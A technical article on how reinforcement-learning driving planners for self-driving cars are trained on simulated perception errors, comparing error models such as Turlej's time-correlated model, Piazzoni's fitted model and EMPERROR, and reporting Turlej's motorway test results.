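# Training reinforcement-learning driving policies to withstand perception errors

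## How a learned planner receives its picture of the road

The planner of a self-driving car, also called its driving policy, is the software that turns a description of the surrounding road into steering, acceleration or a short trajectory to follow. Engineers can write its rules by hand, train it to copy human drivers, or use reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator has the exact position of every vehicle, but a car on a real road must rely on sensors and detection software, which sometimes miss a vehicle, report one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. Researchers therefore add such errors to the simulation, hoping the planner will learn to drive safely despite them. The errors are either random or chosen by an opponent program to do the most harm. Some researchers also fill the simulated road with dangerous traffic.

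### From sensors to steering

For more than two decades, most developers built self-driving cars as a modular pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its stages as sensing, localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. To illustrate one pass through the pipeline, suppose an automated car is driving along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 60 metres behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second in the same lane.

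The radar sends out a radio wave and gets the slow car's distance from the time the echo takes and its relative speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. The camera measures neither directly. A neural network finds the car in the image, and software estimates its distance from its apparent size and position. Turlej's doctoral thesis, *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2023), describes the typical next steps. One car can return several echoes, so the radar software groups them and draws a box around the group. A tracking program then tries to match the box to a car it is already tracking and corrects its earlier estimate with the new measurement, usually using a version of the Kalman filter, which blends a prediction from the last known position and speed with the latest reading. If several updates pass without a matching box, the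 program deletes the track. In a car with both radar and camera, sensor fusion then merges their results.

Perception produces an object list, which gives the class, size, position, heading and speed of each road user it reports. Each estimate builds on the one before, so errors in the list tend to be time-correlated, meaning that they persist or drift over successive updates.

The planner receives the object list, a description of the lanes, the car's own speed and steering angle and, in more highly automated cars, a route. Some modular cars also have a prediction module that forecasts where other vehicles will go; a learned planner can take over part of that work. Simple experimental planners output steering and throttle directly. Turlej notes that planners more commonly output a trajectory, and a low-level feedback controller keeps the car on it. In the example, the list shows a gap of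 60 metres that closes at 10 metres per second. Constant braking at about 0.8 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, brings the car to the slow car's speed just before the gap closes.

Some cars have no object list. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera to controls with a single neural network, and Nebot and Berrio Perez see this "end-to-end" design becoming a dominant commercial strategy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the shift to a poor match between modules, since developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. It also finds the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many systems given that label keep a good deal of internal structure and differ from modular ones mainly in that their parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour.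 A network that maps pixels directly to steering can also misjudge the slow car, but it has no list where a researcher could insert the error. Methods that edit the object list therefore apply directly to modular cars, and to end-to-end systems only where these expose a comparable description of the road.

### Why simulators supply the ground truth

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator because the planner learns partly by crashing. It also needs a great deal of driving. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner on 300 million samples in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. If each sample covered a tenth of a second, that would be almost a year of nonstop driving.

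At that volume, simulating the sensors as well takes a lot of computation. For a camera, the simulator has to render a scene with detailed vehicles, textures and weather at every step, then run the detection network on the image. Developers mostly train these networks on real photographs, so an unrealistic scene may also cause errors that differ from those the network makes on real images. For radar, the simulator has to trace waves as they bounce off vehicles and barriers. Efficient training requires sensor models that run faster than real time, but Turlej observes that those built for testing rarely do.

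Most simulators skip perception and give the planner the ground truth, meaning the true state of the road. Researchers call such a planner privileged. Jaeger and colleagues, whose planner receives a perfect bird's-eye map, say that a real perception system could supply the same inputs, but less accurately.

A perception error model can bring the errors back with less computation than simulating sensors would take. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) write the object list as W + E, where W is the true world and E is the perception error, meaning any difference between the list and the true world. The plus sign is loose notation, since an error such as a missing car is not a number. The model is a program that produces W + E directly from W, and the car's response is DP(W + E), where DP is the driving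 policy. The error may be a false negative, such as a real car missing from the list, a false positive, such as a listed car that does not exist, a wrong class, or a wrong value for position, size or speed.

The formula also shows why a detection score alone cannot settle whether a car is safe. If the car brakes for a cyclist that the list labels a pedestrian, the error may do no harm. Losing track of the slow car for a few seconds may barely lower an average score but still cause a crash. Piazzoni and colleagues cite the fatal collision in March 2018 between an experimental automated car and a pedestrian crossing in poor light. By their account, the investigation found that the car's decision-making was not robust to realistic perception errors. They conclude that neither perception nor the planner is adequate by itself, and that one has to judge the two together.

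### Reinforcement learning on a faulty observation

In reinforcement learning, the state is everything that determines what can happen next, including the position and speed of every vehicle, the road, and the phase of the traffic lights. The observation is what the planner receives, here the object list and lane description. The planner outputs an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, and the simulator then advances the world one step and returns a number, the reward. An episode is one run from the start until the car reaches its destination, crashes or runs out of time. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action given an observation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count less in this total, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

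In *CaRL*, the planner's reward at each step is the percentage of the route completed in that step, multiplied by penalty factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and also subtracts one point, so most of the penalty is the reward the planner can no longer earn on the rest of the route.

A simulator can compute this reward from the ground truth even when it gives the planner a faulty list. If the planner hits a slow car missing from the list, the episode still ends. This lets the planner learn from the consequences of acting on faulty lists thousands of times, without labels showing which entries were wrong.

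This research often uses two training algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and clips each update so that the policy changes only a little at a time. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it is the dominant method in driving research that does not use a learned model of the world. SAC learns from stored experience and adds a bonus to the reward when the policy keeps its choice of actions varied.

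With ground truth as its input, the planner can in principle see everything relevant. Perception errors make the problem partially observed. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), uses a formal version of this problem throughout, in which an observation function O(x|s) gives the probability of receiving observation x when the true state is s. The same x can come from several different states. For example, a list with nothing in the lane ahead may describe an empty lane, or a lane with a slow car that perception has missed. A planner that looks only at the current list has to respond to both in the same way.

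The planner's best response to a lane that looks empty depends on how often such a lane hides a car and how bad each mistake is. Suppose that one apparently empty lane in a thousand hides a slow car, and that driving on would hit it. If the reward penalizes a collision 100 times as heavily as slowing unnecessarily, the expected loss from driving on is about a tenth of the loss from slowing, so the best policy drives on. If it penalizes a collision 10,000 times as heavily, the best policy slows for every lane that looks empty. Both policies follow from the perception error rate and the designers' choice of reward, so neither is a malfunction of the learning algorithm.

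Memory can help the planner distinguish some of these cases. If the list showed a slow car 60 metres ahead half a second ago and now shows nothing, the car is almost certainly still on the road. Schott and colleagues describe the usual remedy of basing the policy on the history of observations, for instance with a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. But training must also reward the planner for using its memory this way. In ground-truth data, cars never disappear from the middle of a lane, so a planner trained on it is never rewarded for continuing to brake after one does.

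### Noise, observation adversaries and traffic adversaries

Schott and colleagues use the term "adversarial training" both for training against opponents that alter what the policy observes and for training against opponents that alter how the world behaves. Random noise is easily grouped with these, but the three differ greatly for a driving planner.

Random noise changes the object list regardless of what the planner is about to do. The simulator might shift the slow car by a distance drawn from a bell curve, or drop it from the list for a random length of time. This is a form of domain randomization, which means varying a simulation widely during training. According to Turlej, the assumption is that a policy that copes with a wide range of random variations should also cope with the real world, as long as the range includes the errors caused by the simulation's simplifications.

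An observation adversary also changes only the list, but it chooses the change that most reduces the planner's reward. It might report the slow car as slightly farther away just as the planner is deciding whether to brake. Researchers limit the adversary with a perturbation bound, written epsilon, which is the largest change it may make to any one input value. Training is then a minimax problem, in which the planner maximizes its reward under the worst change the adversary can find. The bound also determines which errors the planner learns to handle. An adversary that can move the slow car by at most two metres cannot delete it, so training against this adversary gives the planner no practice with missed cars.

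A traffic adversary controls the other vehicles and leaves the list correct. In the example, it makes the slow car brake hard, at 6 m/s², and stop after about 33 metres. The automated car, travelling at 30 m/s, then has about 93 metres in which to stop, and needs to brake at 4.8 m/s² even if it reacts at once. The planner has to learn emergency braking and, better, to keep a longer gap.

Schott and colleagues point out that an adversary that falsifies observations has an effect only if it changes the planner's decision, while one that changes the world affects everything that follows, whatever the planner decides. A planner trained only against adversarial traffic may gain some protection against late detections, because keeping a longer gap gives it more time to react in both cases, but its training has not included errors in its object list.

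### Robustness, immunity and the argument for training on errors

A planner is robust to a stated set of errors if those errors harm it less than they would harm a comparable planner without the special training. No planner that depends on its observations can be immune, meaning that no error could harm it. If every error is possible, the same observations could come from any road, so they tell the planner nothing. Schott and colleagues similarly note that as the set of disturbances used in training grows extremely large, the policy ends up giving every action the same probability in every state.

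A planner can be safe without being immune to perception errors. The automotive standard ISO 26262, which Turlej quotes, defines safety as "the absence of unreasonable risk". Some collisions are beyond any planner's control, such as being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Training on errors has to lower the remaining risk far enough while preserving the planner's nominal performance, meaning its safety and speed when there are no errors and no adversary. The second condition is necessary because a planner could withstand every perception error by never driving.

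The claim that such training makes a planner safe under imperfect perception rests on four premises:

1. Coverage: the errors in training resemble those on the road, or exceed them.
2. Sufficiency: the faulty input still contains enough information for a safe choice.
3. Learning: training finds that choice, at an acceptable cost in nominal performance.
4. Transfer: the gain holds for errors outside the training set and for real vehicles.

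Simulated errors don't cover the real ones if the simulator drops a slow car for single updates while real perception loses it for seconds at a time. Turlej (2024), in a summary with the same title as the thesis, doubts that simple random errors are enough, because the errors of real perception systems tend to be correlated over time.

Whether the planner's input is sufficient depends on the sensors and on physics, and more training cannot make it so. Suppose perception misses the slow car from the start. If the car enters the list after three seconds, 30 metres remain, and braking at 1.7 m/s² avoids the collision. After five seconds, the planner must brake hard, at 5 m/s². After five and a half, it would need 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road, and if the lanes on both sides are occupied, no planner can avoid the collision. It could only have driven more slowly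 beforehand in case the list was incomplete.

Even where a safe choice exists, the learning algorithm may miss it, or may produce a planner that brakes whenever an object flickers in the list, risking a rear-end collision. The planner also may not handle errors that differ from those in its training. For example, a planner trained with misplaced cars may encounter a car whose reported position is right but whose reported speed is wrong. Radar can produce this error when it picks up a strong echo from a spinning wheel, because the top of the wheel moves at twice the speed of the car.

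The argument depends more on the transfer premise when the training errors match the real ones poorly. If they matched closely, the planner would seldom have to cope with unfamiliar errors. The argument depends on the sufficiency premise however close the match is, because a planner cannot recover information that perception left out of its input.

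## Which perception errors are modelled and how

Most perception error models mainly simulate vehicles that are missed, falsely detected or misplaced. The models differ widely in how long an error lasts. Little work covers errors in traffic light detection, maps or the car's estimate of its own position.

### What can go wrong in the object list

A real object can be absent from the list for several reasons. Every sensor has a limited range. With a radar that reaches 80 metres, a car at 130 km/h has just over two seconds' notice of a stationary queue. Objects can also be hidden from view (occlusion), as when a van hides a stopped car until the van changes lanes. Even with a clear view, detection can come late. Turlej explains that tracking software often waits for several consecutive detections, or for confirmation from a second sensor, before it adds an object to the list. An object already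 on the list can also drop out, for example when a car ahead turns slightly and its radar echo weakens. These are all false negatives, but error models usually treat them separately because their causes and durations differ.

A false positive can occur when a radar wave bounces off a crash barrier and returns as if from a second car. The planner may then brake hard for a car that isn't there while a lorry follows close behind. The tracker keeps lost objects for a while before deleting them, which covers short false negatives but also makes false positives last longer.

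An object can also be listed with wrong values. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, a 2026 paper, illustrates a position error with two estimates of the same truck. The estimate that puts the truck too far ahead is more dangerous because the planner would brake too late. With a speed error, a car that has begun to brake may still be listed at its old speed, so the planner leaves too short a gap. With a size error, a 16-metre lorry might be listed as 6 metres long, and an overtaking car could pull back in while the lorry is still beside it. A heading error can make a car in the next lane seem about to cut in.

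These categories overlap. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a large position error can count as both a false negative and a false positive, because the real car has no matching detection and the detected car seems to be somewhere else.

Misclassification gives an object the wrong label. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the example of a pedestrian mistaken for a stationary object, so a planner would not allow for the pedestrian stepping into the road. Lane-marking errors include lines that are missing, too short or wrongly curved. For example, glare on a wet road may hide the left line, or a lorry may block most of it from view, so that the software has to estimate the rest of a bend from the first few metres.

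Most of these errors do little harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scored missed objects by how hard the car would have to brake for them, and persistent phantoms by how much speed they would make the car lose. On two public datasets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds. An error model can therefore match the average error and still get the dangerous minority wrong.

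### Turlej's chain of operations

Turlej designed an error model for training, so it had to be fast. It imitates a car with short-range radars all round and a forward camera that detects lane markings. The simulator describes each vehicle by its length and width, position, heading, speed and acceleration. Every tenth of a second, the model passes the list of vehicles through four operations:

M = M_state ∘ M_fp ∘ M_fn ∘ M_occ

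The symbol ∘ means that each operation works on the output of the one to its right. M_occ removes vehicles that are out of range or out of sight, M_fn removes some of the visible ones, M_fp adds phantom vehicles, and M_state distorts the reported values.

M_occ is deterministic. It treats every vehicle as a rectangle on a flat map and deletes any that is out of sensor range or hidden by other vehicles beyond a set amount.

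M_fn gives each newly visible vehicle a random detection delay:

T = max(μ, |N(0, σ²)|)

N(0, σ²) is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the bars denote its absolute value, and max takes the larger of the two values. For the delay, μ is 0.3 s and σ is 0.55 s. A vehicle on the list has a 0.001 probability of dropping out at each update. The same formula determines how long it stays missing, with μ = 1.47 s and σ = 1.5 s.

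The thesis labels μ the mean duration, but in the printed formula it is the minimum. About two-thirds of dropouts last exactly 1.47 s and the rest last longer, which gives an average of 1.73 s. For phantoms, the average under this formula is more than four times the labelled mean. The last column below assumes that the code follows the printed formula.

| Event | Probability | μ (labelled "mean") | σ | Average under the formula |
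|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | every newly visible vehicle | 0.3 s | 0.55 s | 0.50 s |
| Dropout | 0.001 per vehicle per update | 1.47 s | 1.5 s | 1.73 s |
| Phantom | 0.0175 per update | 0.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.27 s |

M_fp adds at most one phantom per update, and a new one appears about every six seconds. The model draws the phantom's size, position, heading, speed and acceleration from normal distributions, then moves it along its heading with constant acceleration. The average phantom is the size of an ordinary car and appears 45 metres straight ahead. The printed variances correspond to standard deviations of 4.4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it, so nearly all phantoms start roughly 45 metres ahead, in or close to the car's own lane. The planner therefore gets little practice with phantoms that appear beside the car during a lane change.

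M_state makes the reported values drift. It uses an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which pushes a value at random while pulling it back towards a target. The printed formula is

λ(s − ŝ)Δt + wΔt

where s is the true value, ŝ the previous estimate, Δt the time between updates, λ the strength of the pull and w a random number from a bell curve. This expression can only be a change, not a new estimate. Adding it to the last reported position doesn't work either, because the report would fall far behind a moving car. With λ at 0.11, Turlej's value for distance, the lag behind a car closing at 10 m/s would grow towards 91 metres. The process does what Turlej describes if one applies it to the error e, the reported value minus the true one:

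e_new = (1 − λΔt) e_old + wΔt

Under this reading, each update keeps 98.9% of the previous distance error, so the error halves in about six seconds. It starts with a standard deviation of 1.2 metres. Speed errors start at about 1.5 m/s and halve in 1.4 seconds. Anyone rebuilding the model also has to decide how to scale the random push. The printed formula multiplies it by Δt, while the usual discrete version uses the square root of Δt. At ten updates a second, the long-run distance error is about 0.8 metres with Δt and 2.4 metres with the square root.

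The thesis gives seven values for each drift parameter, two of them zero. If the values follow the order in which the thesis lists a vehicle's properties, the zeros belong to heading and acceleration. The planner would then always receive the true heading of every real vehicle on the list, even though Turlej names orientation as one of the errors to model.

The model handles lane markings in a separate series of steps. It represents each marking as a curve, d(s) = c₃s³ + c₂s² + c₁s + c₀, where d is the sideways distance to the line at a distance s ahead. It samples points along the true line, deletes those that other vehicles hide, and fits a new curve to the remaining points, so a lorry that hides the far end of a bend also distorts the marking's reported shape. It then shortens the visible length by about 5 metres on average and lets both the length and the curve drift.

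Whole markings can vanish too. For the lines of the car's own lane, the probability at each update is

0.001 + 0.01 × (90 − h)/90

where h is the visible length in metres, up to a maximum of 90. If traffic cuts the view from 90 to 30 metres, the probability rises from 0.001 to nearly 0.008. The chance of recovery grows the longer the line has been missing, and with Turlej's values a typical loss lasts about a second and a half.

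In heavy traffic, the object model took about 7 milliseconds per update on one processor thread and the lane model took about 37 milliseconds, both well within the tenth of a second each update represents. Turlej calls the object model's parameter values "exemplary" and did not test them on recorded sensor data. Turlej argues in the thesis that statistical accuracy matters less than whether the trained planner drives better, and notes that no open dataset paired object-level radar output with ground truth.

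However, the coverage premise depends on the values. Under the printed formula, about one in 3,600 newly visible vehicles has a detection delay of more than two seconds, and about one in 20 million has a delay of more than three. If a real perception system sometimes takes three seconds to report a stopped car, a planner trained on this model has practically no experience of such delays.

### Errors that last

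For comparison, Turlej also built a baseline model whose errors are independent from one update to the next. At each update, every vehicle has a 10% chance of being hidden, and new Gaussian noise shifts the reported values. The main model hides a given vehicle only about 1.7% of the time after the initial delay, so the baseline looks like the harsher training when judged by detection rate.

Independent misses almost never produce a long gap. If each update has a 10% chance of missing a car, the probability of missing it 15 times in a row, or for 1.5 seconds, is 0.1^15, or 10^-15. At ten updates a second, a planner would have to follow one car for about three million years before such a gap occurred. In the main model, every dropout lasts about 1.5 seconds or longer, and each listed car has one roughly every 100 seconds.

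The length of the gap matters because a vehicle can gain more speed during a longer one. Turlej's planner can accelerate at up to 3.5 m/s². If a car ahead disappears for a single 0.1-second update, the planner's vehicle can gain up to 0.35 m/s before the car reappears. Over 1.5 seconds, it can gain more than 5 m/s.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a safety case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Successive camera images show almost the same scene from almost the same angle, so whatever causes a miss in one is likely to cause a miss in the next. If each detection instead failed independently 10% of the time, a run of 14 misses would have a probability of 10^-14, and the designers could ignore it. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with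 Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that trackers typically assume independent errors, but some detectors fail so persistently that tracking brings limited benefit.

Piazzoni and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of gap length in simulation. They had Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, follow a slower vehicle that kept disappearing from the object list. A two-state Markov chain determined whether the vehicle was visible or missing at each step, with set probabilities of staying in the same state or switching. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

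Frequent short failures can still be dangerous if they erase an object's tracking history. In another test, a pedestrian crossing the road was always on the list, but the tracker sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of this approached one half at each update, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Turlej's dropouts do not reproduce this failure, because vehicles reappear with a speed estimate.

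Persistence matters for inaccurate values too, because averaging removes independent noise much faster than correlated noise. Suppose a tracker averages n measurements of a car's position, and each error has a correlation of ρ with the one before. The standard deviation of the average, as a fraction of that of a single measurement, is

√{[1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ^k] / n}

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. For 20 updates of independent noise, the fraction is 0.22, so a typical error of 2 metres shrinks to 0.45 metres. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.59, leaving 1.2 metres. With 0.989, Turlej's value for distance, it is 0.96, and two seconds of averaging achieve almost nothing. A planner trained only on independent noise can learn to rely on errors cancelling out, which real ones may not do.

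### Models fitted to real detectors

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) took the error rates in *PEM* from recorded drives. They replayed 1,000 nuScenes recordings, each 20 seconds long, through Apollo's perception software and compared the objects it reported with the dataset's labels, which give the true positions twice a second. The software counted a reported object as a match for a real one if they were within 10 metres of each other.

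They then divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre-deep rings, and sorted the objects in each zone into four levels of visibility. Seven numbers describe the errors for each combination of zone and visibility level. Two are the probabilities, in a Markov chain, that a detected object stays detected and that a missed one reappears. For example, if a missed object has an 80% chance of staying missed at each step, the average gap lasts five steps. The other five numbers describe a bell curve for errors in distance and angle. Some zones contain few recorded objects, so the fitting procedure pulls their values towards those of neighbouring zones.

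The resulting model captures how missed detections depend on distance, direction and occlusion, and how they persist. Position errors persist only in part, because each zone has a fixed average error but the random part is redrawn at every update, so it cannot drift as it can in Turlej's model. The model produces no false positives, because it computes errors only for objects that exist, and it adds no errors to speed, size or class.

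Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate versions of a perception error model to the front camera, to lidar (a laser scanner), and to camera, lidar and radar together, then used each in simulated drives with Apollo. The car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs with the camera version, and never with the other two. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other sensors did. The failures came from its position errors, which a model of detection rates alone would have left out.

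This result differs from the 2020 study, in which fresh position noise of up to 12% of the distance made little difference in a similar test. The camera's errors may have been larger, or their fixed part may have mattered, but the studies used different versions of Apollo, so the cause remains uncertain. The studies also do not show how a real car would have behaved. Piazzoni and colleagues say that properly validating a model fitted to real data would require physical tests.

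*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to imitate three camera-based detectors, DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR, also on nuScenes. The network starts with a candidate detection for each real object and adds 128 candidates that match no real object and can become false positives. It compares all the candidates with one another and with a map, then draws 32 random numbers for each one to represent a plausible pattern of error. A decoder turns these numbers into a box, a velocity and a score for each class of object, and candidates with low scores drop out.

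During training, a second encoder also receives the real detector's output and learns to produce numbers from which the network can reproduce that output. A penalty keeps the two encoders' outputs close, so that the network can later generate plausible errors from the ground truth and map alone.

Because the network processes the whole scene, it can reproduce errors that a model working object by object cannot. For example, camera-based detectors often report the same car twice at different distances along the line of sight, or misjudge the headings of a whole row of parked cars. Hanselmann and colleagues measured how much the imitation's precision and errors differed from the real detector's across all confidence levels, where zero is a perfect match. The table gives their results for DETR3D.

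| Difference from the real detector | EMPERROR | Best object-by-object model | Fixed bell-curve noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.082 |
| Position error | 0.053 | 0.116 | 0.479 |
| Heading error | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.453 |
| Velocity error | 0.133 | 0.204 | 0.601 |

EMPERROR's gains for position and velocity are large and hold for the other two detectors, though the gain in position for StreamPETR is small. Hanselmann and colleagues report improvements on every measure, but for heading, EMPERROR did no better than the best simpler model on DETR3D and slightly worse on BEVFormer. Without the extra candidates for false positives, the difference in position error for DETR3D doubled to 0.115.

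These scores measure errors only at single moments, so they don't test whether EMPERROR misses objects for realistic lengths of time. Its input is the current scene, not the errors it produced a moment earlier. It will probably miss a half-hidden car in several successive updates because the scene hardly changes, but nothing else links one update's errors to the next. The scores also average over all errors, most of which were harmless by the measure of Kaul and colleagues.

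Both fitted models were built for testing planners. EMPERROR would probably be fast enough for training too. It processed about 190 scenes a second on an older graphics card, and at that rate one card would get through the 300 million samples used for *CaRL* in 18 days. A training model could combine EMPERROR's range of errors with errors that persist over time, as Turlej's do, but the durations would have to be fitted to recordings from the perception system being modelled.

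### What the models leave out

Turlej's object list has no field for class, and the simulated traffic consists only of vehicles, though the same format could describe pedestrians and cyclists. This may suit motorway driving, but a planner meant for city streets isn't trained on cases such as a cyclist disappearing behind a parked van. EMPERROR covers the ten nuScenes classes, including pedestrians and bicycles, and can assign an object the wrong class. The 2023 model of Piazzoni and colleagues doesn't distinguish between classes.

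None of the three models produces errors in traffic lights, maps or localization, which is the car's estimate of its own position. In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues divided the car's surroundings into the map, its own position and other road users, and modelled only the last. EMPERROR receives a correct map, and so does the planner in its tests. Turlej's lane-marking errors overlap with some map faults, but a localization error can shift everything the planner takes from the map. If the car's estimated position is a metre to the left of its true position, a planner that follows the mapped lane will steer a metre too far to the right.

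Turlej's model covers latency only partly. It delays an object's first appearance but then reports the object without any fixed lag. In a real car, sensing and computation take time, so the whole object list is slightly out of date. If the list is 0.2 seconds old and the gap to a car ahead is closing at 20 m/s, that car is 4 metres nearer than its listed position.

Weather changes error rates. The 2020 study proposed a term for light and fog but did not test it, and the 2023 model leaves weather to future work. *CODEI* (2025), which helps designers choose sensors and software, lets false-negative and false-positive rates vary with object size, distance, daylight and weather. A single average rate can hide this variation. Suppose a detector misses 1% of cars in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 5% of the time. The average is about 2%, but training a planner at a constant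 2% does not expose it to the 20% miss rate it would face in heavy rain.

Rain and glare also affect many objects at once. In Turlej's model, each vehicle goes undetected independently of the others, so three particular cars are all undetected at once for only about one second in every 57 hours. Low sun on a camera could hide all three for several seconds. EMPERROR can link errors between objects, but only in patterns that occurred in its training recordings, and it has no input for weather or a damaged sensor.

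Errors can also enter after perception. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on predicting where road users will go usually assumes perfect input. A car with a separate prediction module may therefore turn a small speed error into a badly wrong forecast.

Some studies model much simpler errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) covers misdetection and measurement noise. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes random jumps, noise and a bounded bias, such as a slightly misaligned camera might cause.

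Adversarial methods bound the error rather than imitate a sensor. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which introduced the CARRL method, tests perturbations of 0.03 to 0.07. Their physical size depends on how the planner's inputs are scaled. If 1 stands for 100 metres, 0.05 is 5 metres. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies bounded attacks and random noise to observations in a pedestrian-avoidance task, including another agent's position and velocity. Such bounds can cover many inaccurate values, including persistent ones, but not cars that perception fails to detect.

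The table compares the three detailed models and notes where other studies add something. "No" means the model does not generate the error explicitly.

| Error | Turlej | Piazzoni and colleagues, 2023 | Hanselmann and colleagues | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited range, occlusion | Yes | Through detection rates | Learned from recordings | |
| Late detection | Yes | Only as initial misses | No | |
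| False negative | Yes, lasting | Yes, lasting | Yes, no memory | *CODEI*: rates only |
| False positive | Yes, lasting | No | Yes, with duplicates | *CODEI*: rates only |
| Position | Drifting | Fixed bias plus fresh noise | Yes, no memory | Bounded changes in adversarial studies |
| Speed | Drifting | No | Yes, no memory | Bounded changes in adversarial studies |
| Size | Drifting | No | Yes, no memory | |
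| Heading | Apparently not for real vehicles | No | Yes, no memory | |
| Lane markings | Yes | No | No | |
| Misclassification | No | No | Yes | |
| Pedestrians, cyclists | No | Not separated by class | Yes | Pedestrians in *Certifiable Robustness* |
| Traffic lights | No | No | No | |
| Map, localization | No | No | No | |
| Latency of the whole list | No | No | No | |
| Weather as a variable | No | No | No | *CODEI* |
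| Linked errors across objects | No | No | Yes, within one scene | |

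## Training on random perception errors

Training on random errors changes ordinary reinforcement learning very little. The planner acts on a faulty object list, but the learning algorithm still searches for the policy with the highest average reward,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the average, E, covers both the random traffic and the random errors. An error therefore influences the planner in proportion to how often it occurs and how much it costs.

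The simplest version of this training adds plain noise to the object list. If plain noise prepared a planner well enough for real errors, developers would have little need for elaborate error models. Turlej tested whether it does by training otherwise identical planners on no errors, on plain noise and on errors that persist.

### Turlej's three planners

All three planners learned with PPO on simulated motorways with one to four lanes, curves, merges and exits, in traffic ranging from none to jams. One received the ground truth, another independent noise from the baseline model, and the third errors from the time-correlated model. Each training run took about 24 hours on 80 processor cores.

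Every tenth of a second, the planner receives the car's own speed and acceleration, along with data on up to ten vehicles and up to six lane markings. These inputs are combined by a transformer, a type of network that relates every item in a list to every other. Further layers output a steering angle and an acceleration between −3.5 and 3.5 m/s². The input includes the car's previous acceleration but no earlier object lists. When a car ahead drops off the list, the planner has no record of it, so its main protection is the distance it has already kept.

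The reward is 0.04 points per step for driving at the speed limit, with small deductions for harsh acceleration, steering, straying from the centre of the lane and being on course to hit another vehicle. A collision deducts 10 points and ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, all future speed rewards together are worth at most 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4 points, so a crash lowers the total reward by up to 14 points. Driving 6% slower permanently lowers it by 0.24 points, which is worthwhile if it prevents an imminent crash in about one case in 60. An error that causes a crash once in 100,000 cases reduces the total by 0.00014 points on average, so permanently driving even 0.01% slower to prevent it would lower the total reward.

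### Results on the motorway

Turlej ran each planner for 100 episodes in each of the three environments. An episode lasted 1,000 simulation steps, or 50 seconds, unless the car hit another vehicle or a barrier first. The table gives the share of episodes that failed.

| Planner trained on | Tested on ground truth | Tested on independent noise | Tested on time-correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
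| Ground truth | 3% | 48% | 84% |
| Independent noise | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Time-correlated errors | 3% | 2% | 3% |

The planner trained on ground truth kept short gaps to other vehicles. When a phantom appeared in front of it, or a real car was detected late, it steered violently and often hit a barrier or another vehicle. Turlej found that barrier collisions after such swerves were the most common reason episodes ended early. With time-correlated errors, the average episode lasted less than 15 seconds.

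Independent noise also provoked violent reactions, but each phantom vanished after a tenth of a second. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a swerving car moves only 2 centimetres in that time before it begins to correct itself. If the phantom stays and the car swerves for a full second, it moves 2 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

Training on independent noise made the planner keep longer gaps. In both faulty environments, it failed far less often than the planner trained on ground truth. It still sometimes swerved in response to persistent errors, and Turlej calls its 27% failure rate "unacceptably poor". The planner trained on time-correlated errors drove cautiously and, by Turlej's account, responded appropriately to late detections and phantoms.

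This caution made the planner trained on time-correlated errors about 6% slower when given ground truth. It averaged 26.0 m/s, against 27.6 m/s for the planner trained without errors. It also braked heavily 2.7 times per episode instead of 1.7, and its average acceleration or deceleration was about 50% greater. The planner trained on independent noise was the fastest of the three, at 29.1 m/s, so training on noise does not always slow a planner down.

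A 3% failure rate is also far from safe. At the reported speeds and episode lengths, it means one failure every 41 kilometres with time-correlated errors. The planner trained on ground truth failed every 45 kilometres even with perfect input, so much of the remaining risk probably comes from its basic driving ability or the simulated traffic.

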